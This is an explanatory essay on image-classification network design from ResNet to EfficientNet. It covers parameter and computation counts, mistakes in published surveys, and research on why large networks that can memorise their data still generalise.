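By 2015 researchers could train networks with tens of layers by using better starting weights and batch normalisation, which rescales each channel's values to a standard mean and spread over a small group of training examples. But *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) reported that adding more layers to a plain stack of convolutions eventually increased its error. On ImageNet, a plain 34-layer network had a top-1 error of 28.54%, compared with 27.94% for an 18-layer one.

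Overfitting could not explain this, because the 34-layer network also had higher training error. Kaiming He and colleagues called it the degradation problem. It is puzzling because a deeper network can always compute the same function as a shallower one by copying its layers and having every added layer pass its input on unchanged. Gradient descent did not find this solution or any other as good.

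Kaiming He and colleagues also thought vanishing gradients were an unlikely cause. They checked that the signals passing backwards through the plain networks kept a healthy size. Training for three times as long did not remove the problem either. They conjectured that deep plain networks converge extremely slowly, and left the reason for later study.

Their remedy, the residual network or ResNet, adds a shortcut around every two or three layers:

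y = F(x) + x

Here x is the input to the block, F is what its layers compute, and y is the output. If the block should ideally return its input unchanged, training only has to push F towards zero, which He and colleagues expected to be easier than making several non-linear layers reproduce their input. The shortcut also helps the backward pass, because the error signal can bypass the layers through the addition.

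An identity shortcut has no parameters and requires only an addition, so the researchers could compare networks of equal depth, width and size, with and without shortcuts, and separate the effect of the design from the effect of size. At 18 layers the shortcuts made almost no difference to the final error. At 34 layers they reduced the top-1 error from 28.54% to 25.03% and the top-5 error from 10.02% to 7.76%. With shortcuts, the 34-layer network now beat the 18-layer one on both training and validation data.

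For still deeper networks, He and colleagues used a "bottleneck" block of three layers. A 1 × 1 convolution reduces 256 channels to 64, a 3 × 3 convolution works on the 64, and another 1 × 1 convolution restores the 256. Ignoring biases, the weights are

(256 × 64) + (3 × 3 × 64 × 64) + (64 × 256) = 69,632

Two 3 × 3 layers working on all 256 channels would need 2 × (3 × 3 × 256 × 256) = 1,179,648 weights, 17 times as many as the bottleneck block. The bottleneck block replaced a block of two 3 × 3 layers with 64 channels and 73,728 weights. It has slightly fewer weights than that block, even though it has one more layer and passes on four times as many channels. The 50-layer ResNet therefore needs 3.8 billion MACs, only slightly more than the 3.6 billion of the 34-layer version.

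The 152-layer ResNet was eight times as deep as VGG-19 but needed fewer MACs (11.3 billion against 19.6 billion) and had fewer parameters (60 million against 144 million). An average of six ResNets won the 2015 contest with a top-5 error of 3.57%. Going from 50 to 152 layers lowered a single ResNet's error from 6.71% to 5.71%, but it also more than doubled the parameters and tripled the computation, so the gain cannot be credited to depth alone.

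### The 1,202-layer network

Kaiming He and colleagues then tested networks of increasing depth on CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images of 32 × 32 pixels in ten classes. Test error fell steadily from 8.75% with 20 layers to 6.43% with 110. A network with 1,202 layers trained without difficulty and reached a training error below 0.1%, but its test error was 7.93%.

The 6.43% is the best of five runs, which averaged 6.61%, so the true gap is probably nearer 1.3 percentage points than 1.5, still far larger than the variation between runs. Because both networks fitted the training data about equally well, He and colleagues attributed the gap to overfitting. They wrote that the larger network, with 19.4 million parameters against 1.7 million for the 110-layer one, "may be unnecessarily large" for such a small dataset. They had not used dropout or any similarly strong regularisation (measures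 to reduce overfitting), and suggested that adding some might improve the result, but did not test this in the paper.

Others soon obtained better results at this depth, which Huang, Liu and colleagues (2016), in *Densely Connected Convolutional Networks*, tabulate. One method, stochastic depth, skips randomly chosen layers during training. With it, a 1,202-layer ResNet reached 4.91% and a 110-layer one 5.23%, so the order reversed. This fits the overfitting explanation, since skipping layers at random acts as regularisation, but it also shortens the paths through which the network trains. (The table gives the 1,202-layer network 10.2 million parameters. Its layer sizes confirm the original 19.4 million.)

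The ResNet team's follow-up, *Identity Mappings in Deep Residual Networks* (2016), moved normalisation and the ReLU before the convolution in each block. This "pre-activation" design lowered the error from 6.61% to 6.37% at 110 layers and from 5.93% to 5.46% at 164. A 1,001-layer version reached 4.62%. The disappointing result of 2015 is therefore specific to one combination of architecture, training procedure and dataset, and does not set a general limit on depth.

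The follow-up also tested shortcuts with learned gates or 1 × 1 convolutions. These have more parameters than identity shortcuts and can reproduce them exactly, but they gave higher training error. As before, the researchers attributed the more expressive networks' worse fit to optimisation.

### DenseNet: keeping earlier features

Huang and colleagues extended the shortcut idea in DenseNet, where each layer receives the maps of all earlier layers in its block and adds a few of its own. While a ResNet sums the old and new values, a DenseNet places them side by side, so later layers can use the earlier maps in their original form.

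If the block's input has k₀ channels and each layer adds k, which Huang and colleagues call the growth rate, layer ℓ receives k₀ + k(ℓ − 1) channels. In their ImageNet networks, the first block starts with 64 channels, and six layers adding 32 each bring the total to 256. A transition layer then halves the number of channels before the next block. Layers do not have to relearn features that earlier ones have computed, so each can be very narrow, which keeps the parameter count down.

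Huang and colleagues examined whether trained networks reuse old features by averaging the size of the weights that each layer gave to every earlier layer. The weights were spread across many of these layers, and deep layers drew directly on very early ones. This pattern is consistent with feature reuse, although large weights are only a rough sign of importance.

The comparison between DenseNet and ResNet is fairer than most because the researchers used a public ResNet program and changed only the network. On ImageNet, a 201-layer DenseNet with 20 million parameters roughly matched a 101-layer ResNet with more than 40 million. On CIFAR-10, a 100-layer DenseNet with 0.8 million parameters had an error of 4.51%, slightly below the 4.62% of a 1,001-layer ResNet with 10.2 million. The ResNet had a lower training loss but was no more accurate on new images.

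More parameters still helped within the DenseNet family. When training included altered copies of the images, the CIFAR-10 error fell from 5.24% with 1.0 million parameters to 4.10% with 7.0 million and 3.74% with 27.2 million. Without the altered copies, going from 7.0 to 27.2 million parameters raised the error slightly, from 5.77% to 5.83%, and Huang and colleagues suspected overfitting.

### SqueezeNet and MobileNet: small by design

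Other groups set a target accuracy and looked for the smallest network that could reach it. In *SqueezeNet*, Iandola, Han and colleagues (2016) wanted networks small enough to send easily to cars over the air and to fit on programmable chips, some of which have less than 10 MB of memory. AlexNet's parameters take up 240 MB.

SqueezeNet's building block, the Fire module, "squeezes" its input to a few channels with 1 × 1 filters, then expands it with a mix of 1 × 1 and 3 × 3 filters. The first module reduces 96 channels to 16, then outputs 128, using 11,920 parameters, whereas an ordinary 3 × 3 layer from 96 to 128 channels has 110,720. SqueezeNet also has no fully connected layers. It has 1,248,424 parameters in total, about a fiftieth of AlexNet's, and its top-5 accuracy of 80.3% equals that of the AlexNet copy it was compared with.

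SqueezeNet is smaller than AlexNet but requires more computation. Its layer dimensions imply about 833 million MACs per image, some 15% more than AlexNet's 724 million. This follows from the team's goal. *Keynote* (2017), a later account of the project, states that "initially our only metric was model size".

The original SqueezeNet was also less accurate than its design allowed. Iandola and colleagues widened the squeeze layers in steps, and top-5 accuracy rose from 80.3% to 86.0% as the model grew from 4.8 MB to 19 MB. Further widening enlarged the model without improving accuracy. Adding ResNet-style identity shortcuts to the original raised accuracy to 82.5% with no new parameters. Also adding shortcuts with 1 × 1 convolutions made the model 60% larger than the original, but accuracy reached only 82.0%.

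Google's MobileNet was meant to reduce computation as well. Howard, Zhu and colleagues (2017), in *MobileNets*, built it on the depthwise-separable convolution, which splits the work of an ordinary convolution into two steps. First, one small filter per input channel looks for a pattern in that channel alone. Then a 1 × 1 convolution mixes the channels. With M input channels, N output channels, a D × D window and maps of F × F positions, the costs in MACs are

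ordinary: D² · M · N · F²

separable: D² · M · F² + M · N · F²

MobileNet's depthwise separable convolution needs 1/N + 1/D² times as many multiply-accumulate operations (MACs) as a standard convolution with N output channels and a D × D window. For a typical MobileNet layer, with a 3 × 3 window, 512 channels in and out and 14 × 14 maps, this ratio is 1/512 + 1/9, or 0.113. The layer needs 52.3 million MACs instead of 462 million, and 0.27 million weights instead of 2.36 million.

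Howard and colleagues trained the same network with ordinary convolutions to measure how much accuracy MobileNet lost by being smaller. The ordinary version had 29.3 million parameters, used 4.87 billion MACs and reached 71.7% top-1 accuracy. MobileNet reached 70.6% with 4.2 million parameters and 569 million MACs, so it was about one percentage point less accurate with about one-seventh of the parameters and less than one-eighth of the computation.

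Two further experiments separate the effects of depth and computation from that of parameter count. Removing five of MobileNet's separable blocks left 2.9 million parameters and 65.3% accuracy. Narrowing every layer by a quarter instead left 2.6 million parameters and needed about as much computation as the shallower network, but accuracy was 68.4%. At this size, reducing width hurt accuracy less than reducing depth. The other experiment reduced the input image from 224 × 224 to 128 × 128 pixels. The parameter count stayed at 4.2 million, while computation fell by two-thirds and accuracy dropped from 70.6% to 64.4%.

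### EfficientNet: scaling three dimensions together

Designers could thus enlarge a network by adding layers, adding channels or feeding it larger images, and usually chose one of the three. Tan and Le (2019), in *EfficientNet*, found that each helps less and less when used alone. They proposed increasing all of them in a fixed proportion:

depth d = α^φ, width w = β^φ, resolution r = γ^φ, with α · β² · γ² ≈ 2

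The width and resolution factors are squared because computation grows with the square of each. Doubling the number of layers doubles the MACs, but doubling the width quadruples them because every layer then has twice the inputs and twice the outputs. Doubling the height and width of the image also quadruples them because there are four times as many positions. Under this constraint, each increase of φ by one roughly doubles the total MACs. A small search on the starting network gave α = 1.2, β = 1.1 and γ = 1.15. Tan and Le kept these values for every larger version, but acknowledged that a search on the large networks themselves might find better ones.

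The starting network, EfficientNet-B0, came from an automated search that rewarded accuracy and low computation. Its main block comes from *MobileNetV2* (2018), which keeps the depthwise-separable convolution. When Tan and Le enlarged B0 to about 1.8 billion MACs, scaling depth, width and resolution together gave 81.1% top-1 accuracy. Scaling only one of them gave between 78.9% and 79.1%.

The scaling rule made less difference to other networks. On ResNet-50, joint scaling reached 78.8% accuracy and extra depth alone reached 78.1%. Yet EfficientNet-B4 beat the standard ResNet-50 by almost seven percentage points with about the same computation, so most of that lead must come from something other than the rule. Tan and Le also credit better architecture and training settings. They used automatically chosen image alterations and stochastic depth, whereas the ResNet figures came from older training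 methods. Researchers later raised the accuracy of old ResNets by retraining them.

EfficientNet-B7, the largest version, has 66 million parameters and matched the 84.3% accuracy of the best earlier convolutional network, which had 557 million. Its parameter count is close to AlexNet's 61 million, but it does 37 billion MACs per image, about 50 times as many as AlexNet.

### The figures side by side

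Where possible, the figures in the table below come from the original papers or are calculated from the dimensions they give. The parameter and MAC counts for DenseNet-264 come from Tan and Le. Two entries correct numbers in common use. *The History Began from AlexNet* lists 138 million weights and 15.5 million MACs for VGG-19, but both figures belong to VGG-16, and the second should be in billions. He et al. report 15.3 billion MACs for VGG-16, which omits its fully connected layers.

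Errors are for single networks on the validation images. Only rows with the same test method can be compared, because averaging over ten crops typically lowers the top-5 error by almost one percentage point. Layer counts follow each paper's own convention, and EfficientNet counts a block of several convolutions as one layer. Depth rises from 8 to 264 layers by 2016. The parameter count more than doubles, drops to 7 million, rises to 60 million and falls again in the networks designed to be small.

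| Year | Network | Layers | Parameters (millions) | MACs (billions) | Top-5 error | Test method |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---|
| 2012 | AlexNet | 8 | 61.0 | 0.72 | 18.2% | 10 crops |
| 2014 | VGG-16 | 16 | 138 | 15.5 | 9.33% | 10 crops |
| 2014 | VGG-19 | 19 | 144 | 19.6 | 8.0% | whole image |
| 2014 | GoogLeNet | 22 | 7 | 1.5 | 9.15% | 10 crops |
| 2015 | ResNet-50 | 50 | 25.5 | 3.8 | 6.71% | 10 crops |
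| 2015 | ResNet-152 | 152 | 60.0 | 11.3 | 5.71% | 10 crops |
| 2016 | SqueezeNet | 18 | 1.25 | 0.83 | 19.7% | not stated |
| 2016 | DenseNet-264 | 264 | 34 | 6.0 | 5.29% | 10 crops |
| 2017 | MobileNet | 28 | 4.2 | 0.57 | not reported (top-1: 29.4%) | not stated |
| 2019 | EfficientNet-B0 | 18 | 5.3 | 0.39 | 6.7% | 1 crop |
| 2019 | EfficientNet-B7 | not stated | 66 | 37 | 3.0% | 1 crop |

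## What the architecture surveys concluded and how far their figures can be trusted, 2015 to 2021

Students and engineers often learn about these networks from surveys, which collect designs and figures from the original papers. Some are meant for beginners. *Recent Advances in Deep Learning* (2018) aims to help "many novice researchers", and *A Taxonomy of Deep Convolutional Neural Nets for Computer Vision* (Srinivas and colleagues, 2016) was intended as a guide for novice practitioners. Beginners have little reason to recompute a parameter count, so a survey's mistakes can spread. The surveys of this period contain many mistakes, and they also disagree about what made newer networks better.

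### What the surveys covered and how they judged size

Schmidhuber's survey, published in *Neural Networks* in 2015, covers the longest period. He measures depth by credit assignment paths, the chains of cause and effect that link an adjustable part of a system to a later outcome. By this measure, a network can be very deep with few parameters. A recurrent network, for example, reuses the same weights at each step of a sequence, and every step lengthens the path. According to the reference list of *The History Began from AlexNet*, Schmidhuber's 1993 thesis demonstrated credit assignment across the equivalent of 1,200 layers in such a network. The survey also covers many attempts to find simpler networks, in the hope that they would generalise better.

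Srinivas and colleagues started from AlexNet and described how later designers changed it for other tasks, such as locating objects or labelling every pixel. Their survey shows the range of uses, but not whether a larger network does better than a smaller one on the same task. Sze and colleagues wrote in 2017 for hardware engineers and treated size as a drawback. They wanted designers to report the number of weights and multiply-accumulates (MACs) alongside accuracy, but warned that neither count predicts energy use well, because moving data can take more energy than the arithmetic.

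*The State of the Art Survey on Deep Learning Theory and Architectures* (Alom, Taha and colleagues, 2018) covers many more kinds of system, including recurrent networks, networks that generate images, and reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards. The 74-page manuscript is a revised version of *The History Began from AlexNet*. The journal *Electronics* published the final version in 2019 as *A State-of-the-Art Survey on Deep Learning Theory and Architectures*.

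For image classification, Alom and colleagues describe nine designs, from LeNet to FractalNet. They name five as the most popular "because of their state-of-the-art performance on different benchmarks", but omit ResNet, the 2015 winner, from that list. They call the number of parameters an important measure of a model's complexity and say that networks with many layers are better at representing complicated functions. They also explain training methods at length, such as better starting weights, batch normalisation and newer non-linear functions, but their comparison table lists only errors, layers, filter sizes, weights and MACs. A reader of the table will naturally credit the falling errors to architecture, although training improved at the same time.

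Alom and colleagues discuss using one method for different tasks or types of data under the heading "Generalization". They say little anywhere in the survey about how well models perform on new examples. They also write that older methods stop improving beyond a certain amount of data, while deep learning continues to improve. They say a figure "clearly demonstrates" this, but name no dataset or experiment behind it.

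Khan, Sohail and colleagues (2019), in *A Survey of the Recent Architectures of Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, limit themselves to convolutional networks and sort the innovations into seven categories:

- spatial exploitation, meaning the choice of filter sizes
- depth
- multi-path designs, in which shortcuts carry signals past some layers
- width, which includes parallel branches as well as more channels
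- feature-map exploitation, which gives more weight to the more useful maps
- channel boosting, which adds artificial channels to the input
- attention, which emphasises selected regions or maps

Khan and colleagues conclude that the main gains came from restructured processing units and new building blocks, with smaller contributions from hardware, data and parameter tuning. Their categories cannot be used to test that conclusion, because Inception-ResNet belongs to three of them at once, and VGG appears under spatial exploitation rather than depth, although its designers varied depth while holding the rest of the design fixed. Khan's own group proposed channel boosting, another of the categories, and its row in their comparison table has no parameter count, depth or error rate.

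### Whether networks need more depth or more width

*The History Began from AlexNet* cites two papers as having concluded that "Deeper is better", but neither goes that far. In one, Ba and Caruana trained a shallow network to match a deep one. In the other, Urban and colleagues (2016) repeated the attempt on CIFAR-10, using a deep convolutional network as the model to imitate. The imitating networks needed several convolutional layers to come close to its accuracy, but did not have to be as deep. This supports a minimum depth for the task, but not the claim that each further layer helps. The 1,202-layer ResNet had already done worse than a 110-layer one.

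On width, the same passage notes a "controversy whether deep or wide networks are better" and leaves it unresolved. The three papers it cites could not have settled the matter:

- Romero and colleagues, in *FitNets* (2014), trained thin, deep networks to imitate wider, shallower ones. On CIFAR-10 a thin network with about a tenth of the parameters beat its teacher, which favours depth.
- Pandey and Dukkipati, in *To Go Deep or Wide in Learning?* (2014), found that a single layer of infinite width, which they handled mathematically, outperformed deep networks of finite width on some datasets.
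- Mishkin and Matas, in *All You Need Is a Good Init* (2015), proposed a way to set starting weights, which is a different subject.

The 2016 work by Zagoruyko and Komodakis, which made ResNets wider and shallower, would have been more relevant. The survey cites it elsewhere but not in this passage. In the table by Khan and colleagues, the 28-layer wide network has an error of 3.89% on CIFAR-10, against 6.43% for the 110-layer ResNet. This is good evidence against a simple preference for depth, but weaker evidence for width, because the wide network has 36.5 million parameters and the ResNet 1.7 million.

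Alom and colleagues dropped the preprint's claim that deeper networks are better when they revised their survey. Their manuscript omits the passage, and the published *A State-of-the-Art Survey on Deep Learning Theory and Architectures* has only a neutral sentence saying that some articles examine whether deep networks need to be deep, followed by a list of related papers. Anyone who cites the survey for the original claim is therefore relying on the preprint.

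### What researchers found when they measured the networks

Canziani, Paszke and Culurciello (2016), in *An Analysis of Deep Neural Network Models for Practical Applications*, ran leading ImageNet networks on a Jetson TX1, a small computer board for embedded devices. They measured time, memory and power, and compared accuracy on a single crop of each image, which avoids differences in how the contest entries were tested.

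Power draw hardly depended on the network or on how many images it processed at once, so a network that took twice as long per image used about twice the energy. Time closely followed the number of operations. The survey described the relation between accuracy and time as hyperbolic, meaning that small gains in accuracy took much more time near the top. Parameter counts were a poor guide to accuracy, since the VGG networks had by far the most parameters but were less accurate than the larger ResNets.

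Bianco and colleagues ran their later comparison on the same kind of board and on a workstation with a high-end graphics card. They found no linear relationship between complexity and accuracy, which is compatible with the hyperbolic relationship reported earlier. They also noted that SE-ResNeXt-50, a ResNet descendant, reached high accuracy with relatively few operations.

From the smallest EfficientNet to the largest, computation rises 95-fold while the top-5 error roughly halves. Yet even the smallest matches ResNet-50's error with a tenth of the computation.

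### Errors in the survey by Alom and colleagues

Alom and colleagues give 105,705,600 parameters for AlexNet's first layer, which has 34,944. They multiply its 290,400 outputs by 364 parameters each, ignoring weight sharing. CS231n's *Convolutional Neural Networks (CNNs / ConvNets)*, the notes for a Stanford course, includes the same product, but only as a step towards the correct figure. The survey's figure for this one layer exceeds the 61 million parameters it gives for the whole network a few lines later. It is close to the layer's MAC count, which is 290,400 × 363, or about 105.4 million.

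They also get the general rule for counting parameters wrong. Their example layer has 5 × 5 windows, 32 input maps and 64 output maps, so it has (5 × 5 × 32 + 1) × 64 = 51,264 parameters. Their formula, F × (F + 1) × input maps × output maps, where F is the window width, would give 61,440. Their worked example instead multiplies 5 × 5 × 33 by 64, which is 52,800, but they print the result as 528,000, about ten times the correct count.

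The MAC counts in the text often disagree with those in the survey's own table:

| Network | MACs in the text | MACs in the table |
|---|---:|---:|
| AlexNet | 724 million | 724 million |
| VGG | 15.5 million (for VGG-19) | 15.5 billion (for VGG-16) |
| GoogLeNet | 1.53 billion | 1.43 billion |
| ResNet-50 | 3.9 million | 3.9 billion |

ResNet-50 needs more than five times as much computation as AlexNet, but the text alone implies that it needs less than a hundredth as much. The text also describes GoogLeNet's computation as "far lower than that of AlexNet or VGG". This is true of VGG, but GoogLeNet needs about twice as many MACs as AlexNet.

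The table is generally more reliable than the text. Its breakdown of AlexNet by layer type is identical to the one in *Hardware for Machine Learning*, so Alom and colleagues may have copied it from there or from a related publication. But the table lists 16 convolutional layers for VGG-16, where the text correctly lists 13. It also lists 1 million weights for ResNet-50's fully connected layer. That layer connects 2,048 inputs to 1,000 classes, so it has about 2 million weights, which, added to the 23.5 million convolutional weights, match the stated total of 25.5 million.

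The description of AlexNet contains other errors. The text lists three convolutional and two fully connected layers, while the table correctly lists five and three. It also repeats the original paper's mistaken input width of 224 pixels. Alom and colleagues claim that the 2013 network ZFNet "dramatically" reduced the number of parameters by using 7 × 7 filters instead of 11 × 11. With 96 filters, the change saves 20,736 parameters, about 0.03% of AlexNet's total.

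### Accuracy from many networks, cost from one

The survey's accuracy figures aren't directly comparable with its computation figures. Its table lists errors of 16.4% for AlexNet and 6.7% for GoogLeNet, which come from averaging the predictions of several networks, but the weights and MACs beside them are for one network processing one image. A single GoogLeNet processing a single crop, which takes 1.43 billion MACs, had an error of 10.07%.

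The same mismatch affects a claim about human performance. Alom and colleagues write that ResNet-152 had an error of 3.57%, and their chart puts human error at 5%, but the 3.57% came from six ResNets combined. Whether a single ResNet-152 beat the human figure depended on the test method. Its error was 5.71% when tested on ten crops and 4.49% in a more elaborate test at several image sizes.

Alom and colleagues also cite ResNet as proof that deep learning is "highly scalable", saying that it has 1,202 layers and often runs at supercomputing scale. Only one experimental version, for the small images of CIFAR-10, had 1,202 layers. That version shows that gradient descent can train a very deep network, which is a much narrower claim than scalability. For the reference to supercomputers, the survey cites a paper on software from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, where two of the survey's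 authors worked. One of them, Brian Van Essen, was also the paper's lead author.

### Whether later versions and surveys corrected the figures

*Electronics* published the survey in March 2019 as *A State-of-the-Art Survey on Deep Learning Theory and Architectures*. The published version still has these errors: the 105,705,600 parameters, the 528,000, the MACs in millions, the claim that GoogLeNet needs less computation than AlexNet, and the description of ResNet as a 1,202-layer network. The claim that history began with AlexNet was removed from the title but remains in the abstract.

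Revision also introduced at least one mistake. For networks with batch normalisation, *The History Began from AlexNet* recommends "Use less distortion of images in the training set". The journal version changed this to "Useless distortion of images in the training set".

Khan and colleagues avoid several of these errors. They give LeNet-5 60,000 parameters, as Sze and colleagues do. But like Alom and colleagues, they attribute VGG-16's 138 million parameters to the 19-layer VGG. They also give GoogLeNet 4 million parameters instead of about 7 million. Their ImageNet entry for ResNet combines the parameter count of the 50-layer version, the depth of the 152-layer version and the error of the six-network average, so it doesn't describe any single network.

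They label every error in their table as top-5, which cannot be true of the CIFAR-10 results. CIFAR-10 has only ten classes, and the 6.43% listed for ResNet is the share of images for which its top prediction was wrong. The ImageNet error listed for Xception, a 2017 network, is 0.055, evidently 5.5% written as a fraction. The depths are not comparable either. The table lists 159 layers for Inception-V3 and 70 for its successor, Inception-V4. The larger figure probably includes normalisation and activation steps, which the software library Keras counted as layers.

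Both surveys also misreport the degradation problem that ResNet solved. Alom and colleagues write that Kaiming He designed ResNet to avoid vanishing gradients, and Khan and colleagues present shrinking gradients as the main challenge for deep networks. The ResNet team had thought vanishing gradients were unlikely to be the cause of the degradation. Khan and colleagues add that depth generally improves generalisation and that its main drawback is overfitting, but overfitting did not cause the degradation.

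The surveys are still useful for finding designs and the papers that introduced them. Their figures are safe to use only once a reader has checked that the parameters, computation and error all belong to the same network under the same test. Some mistakes are serious enough to change a conclusion. Khan and colleagues' table lists a 152-layer ResNet with 3.6% error and 25.6 million parameters, but the network actually has 60 million, so the table makes added depth seem to require almost no extra parameters.

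### Contests that scored accuracy and ignored cost

The ImageNet contest ranked entries by error and set no limit on computation, so entrants had good reason to average many networks over many crops. Even a small gain could decide the ranking. GoogLeNet's winning entry used about 1.5 trillion MACs per image. Canziani, Paszke and Culurciello complained in 2016 that researchers had not properly accounted for the resource use of winning models.

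Networks were chosen for surveys in this period largely by their contest results. The main accuracy chart of Alom and colleagues shows only contest winners, one runner-up and the human score. The table by Khan and colleagues lists more than 20 architectures but has no column for computation. It omits SqueezeNet and MobileNet, which were designed to be small or to need little computation, and the survey discusses lightweight networks only in its text. Choosing winners still did not produce a record of steadily rising parameter counts, since no network after 2014 in the table has more parameters than VGG.

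The lack of a column for computation also leads Khan and colleagues to mistakenly attribute VGG's heavy computation to its 138 million parameters. Most of these parameters are in the fully connected layers, which perform less than 1% of the network's MACs.

In *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture*, Koch and Peterson (2024) use interviews and computational analysis to place such contests in a longer history. Until the late 1980s, they argue, AI researchers judged progress mainly through peer review and theoretical agreement. After funders lost patience, the United States government steered the field towards benchmarks, which measure predictive accuracy on shared datasets. Benchmarks gave funders a clear measure of progress and let newcomers contribute quickly. Koch and Peterson think benchmarks also discouraged researchers from exploring alternatives to ever-larger deep learning models.

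The ImageNet record only partly fits this account. Accuracy was the sole criterion, yet GoogLeNet won with about a ninth of AlexNet's parameters and ResNet-152 with about as many as AlexNet, so the contest rewarded new designs as well as size. It still encouraged entrants to use more and more computation at test time, which parameter counts do not measure. This kind of history can show why researchers pursued accuracy, but not what they would have built under a different scoring rule.

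In *Hype, Sustainability, and the Price of the Bigger-is-Better Paradigm in AI* (2024), Varoquaux, Luccioni and Whittaker criticise the pursuit of size. They dispute that larger scale improves performance and that all interesting problems need large models. They argue that demand for computation grows faster than performance, which raises costs, increases environmental damage and concentrates power in a few companies. They add that the pursuit of size draws attention away from applications in areas such as health and education, where the largest models may not be the most useful.

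The computer scientist Rich Sutton had defended a nearly opposite view in his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*. He argued that over 70 years of AI research, general methods that use growing computation had beaten methods built on human knowledge by a wide margin. One of his examples was computer vision, where learned networks had replaced hand-designed features. But Sutton compared kinds of method over decades, which does not establish that the larger of two neural networks available at the same time is the better choice.

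The image networks of 2012 to 2019 support Varoquaux, Luccioni and Whittaker's point that scale was not the only source of improvement. DenseNet matched a ResNet with twice as many parameters when both were trained with the same program. But DenseNet and EfficientNet both generally became more accurate when their designers enlarged them, so these networks do not support the stronger claim that scale played no part.

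## Why networks that can memorise their data still generalise, 2016 to 2026

Classical theory could not guarantee that a network as large as AlexNet would generalise, but it might still apply if training only ever reached a small set of fairly simple functions. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) tested this idea in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* by training standard image networks on random labels.

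### Fitting random labels

Zhang and colleagues replaced the label of each of the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10 with one drawn at random from the ten classes. They trained with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which computes each step from a small batch of examples, and used the same settings as for the true labels. Nothing in a picture predicts a random label, so a network can get the labels right only by memorising them. All four networks in the table did so almost perfectly. The figures are for training without data augmentation or weight decay.

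| Network | Parameters | Training accuracy, random labels | Test accuracy, random labels | Test accuracy, true labels |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Small Inception (related to GoogLeNet) | 1,649,402 | 100.0% | 9.8% | 85.8% |
| Small AlexNet | 1,387,786 | 99.8% | 9.9% | 76.1% |
| Fully connected, three hidden layers | 1,735,178 | 100.0% | 10.5% | 52.4% |
| Fully connected, one hidden layer | 1,209,866 | 99.3% | 10.6% | 50.5% |

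All four networks also reached 100% training accuracy on the true labels, but their test accuracy ranged from 51% to 86%. Their similar parameter counts and identical training accuracy can't explain that range. The two convolutional networks did far better on the test data than the two without convolution.

Memorising took longer than ordinary training, but only by a small constant factor. The networks could even fit images of random noise. When the researchers corrupted only some of the labels, training error stayed at zero while test error rose steadily with the share of wrong labels. The networks had evidently learned the remaining pattern and also memorised the wrong labels.

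The result also held on ImageNet. Inception V3, a successor of GoogLeNet, reached 95.2% training accuracy on 1.28 million images with random labels from 1,000 classes, without any tuning for the task. It still reached 91.2% with dropout and weight decay.

Zhang and colleagues concluded that explicit regularisation, such as data augmentation, dropout and weight decay, can help but is neither necessary nor sufficient for good generalisation. Whether it is necessary depends on how much accuracy one is willing to lose. On the true ImageNet labels, Inception V3 had a top-1 test accuracy of 77.8% with all three methods, 73.0% with augmentation alone, and 59.8% with none. Even with none, it did far better than the 0.1% expected from guessing, but its top-5 accuracy of 80.4% was slightly below the 81.8% of a single AlexNet, although the test methods differed.

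### What the experiment rules out

One common measure of capacity, Rademacher complexity, closely resembles the experiment. For n examples x₁ to xₙ and a class of functions H with outputs between −1 and 1, it is

R(H) = average over random signs σ of { sup over h in H of (1/n) · Σ σᵢ h(xᵢ) }

Each σᵢ is +1 or −1 with equal probability, so R measures how well the best function in the class matches random labels. A class that can match any labels has R = 1, the maximum, so the bound on test error is too high to be informative.

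Every bound that depends only on the architecture and the number of examples has this difficulty, because its value is the same for true and random labels. On random labels, the small Inception network made no training errors and about 90% test errors, so a valid bound of this kind must allow a generalisation gap of about 90 percentage points, even though the gap on the true labels was 14. Uniform stability, which measures how much a training procedure's output changes when one example is replaced, cannot explain the difference either, since it also ignores the labels.

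Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor*, explain that the networks' success in fitting random labels shows that training is not limited to simple functions. If it were, the networks would have failed on those labels, with high training error. They add that if noise makes 10% of labels unpredictable, any classifier that fits its training data perfectly has a gap of at least 10 points between training and test error, however much data it is trained on.

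Hanin and Rolnick found that ReLU networks typically have far fewer linear pieces than their capacity allows. The number still grows with the number of neurons, so this finding does not explain why a wider network would generalise better than a narrow one.

The experiment does not contradict classical theory, and it still allows for generalisation bounds that depend on the labels or on the particular network that training produces.

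### Double descent

Belkin, Hsu and colleagues (2018), in *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off*, proposed that the classical U-shaped curve is only the left half of a longer one. In this longer curve, which they named double descent, test error falls as model capacity grows, rises to a peak near the interpolation threshold, where the model has just enough capacity to fit the training data exactly, and then falls again.

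A clear example is a random-feature model, a two-layer network whose first layer keeps its random starting weights while training changes only the second. With 10,000 MNIST digits as training data, test error peaked at 10,000 features, where the model was useless as a classifier. With more features, the error fell below its lowest value before the peak. The kernel machine, the mathematical limit of infinitely many features, gave the best result.

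Belkin and colleagues found a similar curve for a network with one hidden layer trained on 4,000 digits. The threshold was at about 40,000 parameters (roughly 50 hidden neurons), or one parameter for every combination of example and class. By the same rule, ImageNet would require about a billion parameters, more than many ImageNet networks had, so they concluded that the classical curve was the better guide there. That estimate is hard to reconcile with the random-label experiment, in which Inception V3 nearly memorised ImageNet with about 24 million parameters. Belkin and colleagues trained their models to match a target value for every class, which is stricter than ranking the right class first, so the threshold does not fall at the same ratio of parameters to examples for every kind of training.

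In *Deep Double Descent*, Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019) defined a training procedure's effective complexity as the number of examples it can fit. They expected that test error could rise near the threshold where this number roughly equals the number of training examples. They trained 18-layer ResNets of varying width for 4,000 passes through the data. On CIFAR-10 with 15% of the labels deliberately corrupted, test error peaked near the threshold and then fell as the networks grew wider.

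Without corrupted labels, the peak on CIFAR-10 became a plateau. On CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, a peak appeared even with clean labels. Nakkiran and colleagues suggest that at the threshold there is effectively only one function that fits the data, and making it fit a few wrong labels ruins its predictions elsewhere. A larger network can represent many functions that fit the data, some of which fit the wrong labels with little harm to other predictions.

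A network can also fit more data when it trains for longer, and the researchers found double descent over training time too. The test error of a large network fell, rose as the network began to fit the corrupted labels, and fell again. For a medium-sized network that could only just fit its data, test error followed the classical curve, falling and then rising, so stopping training early was better.

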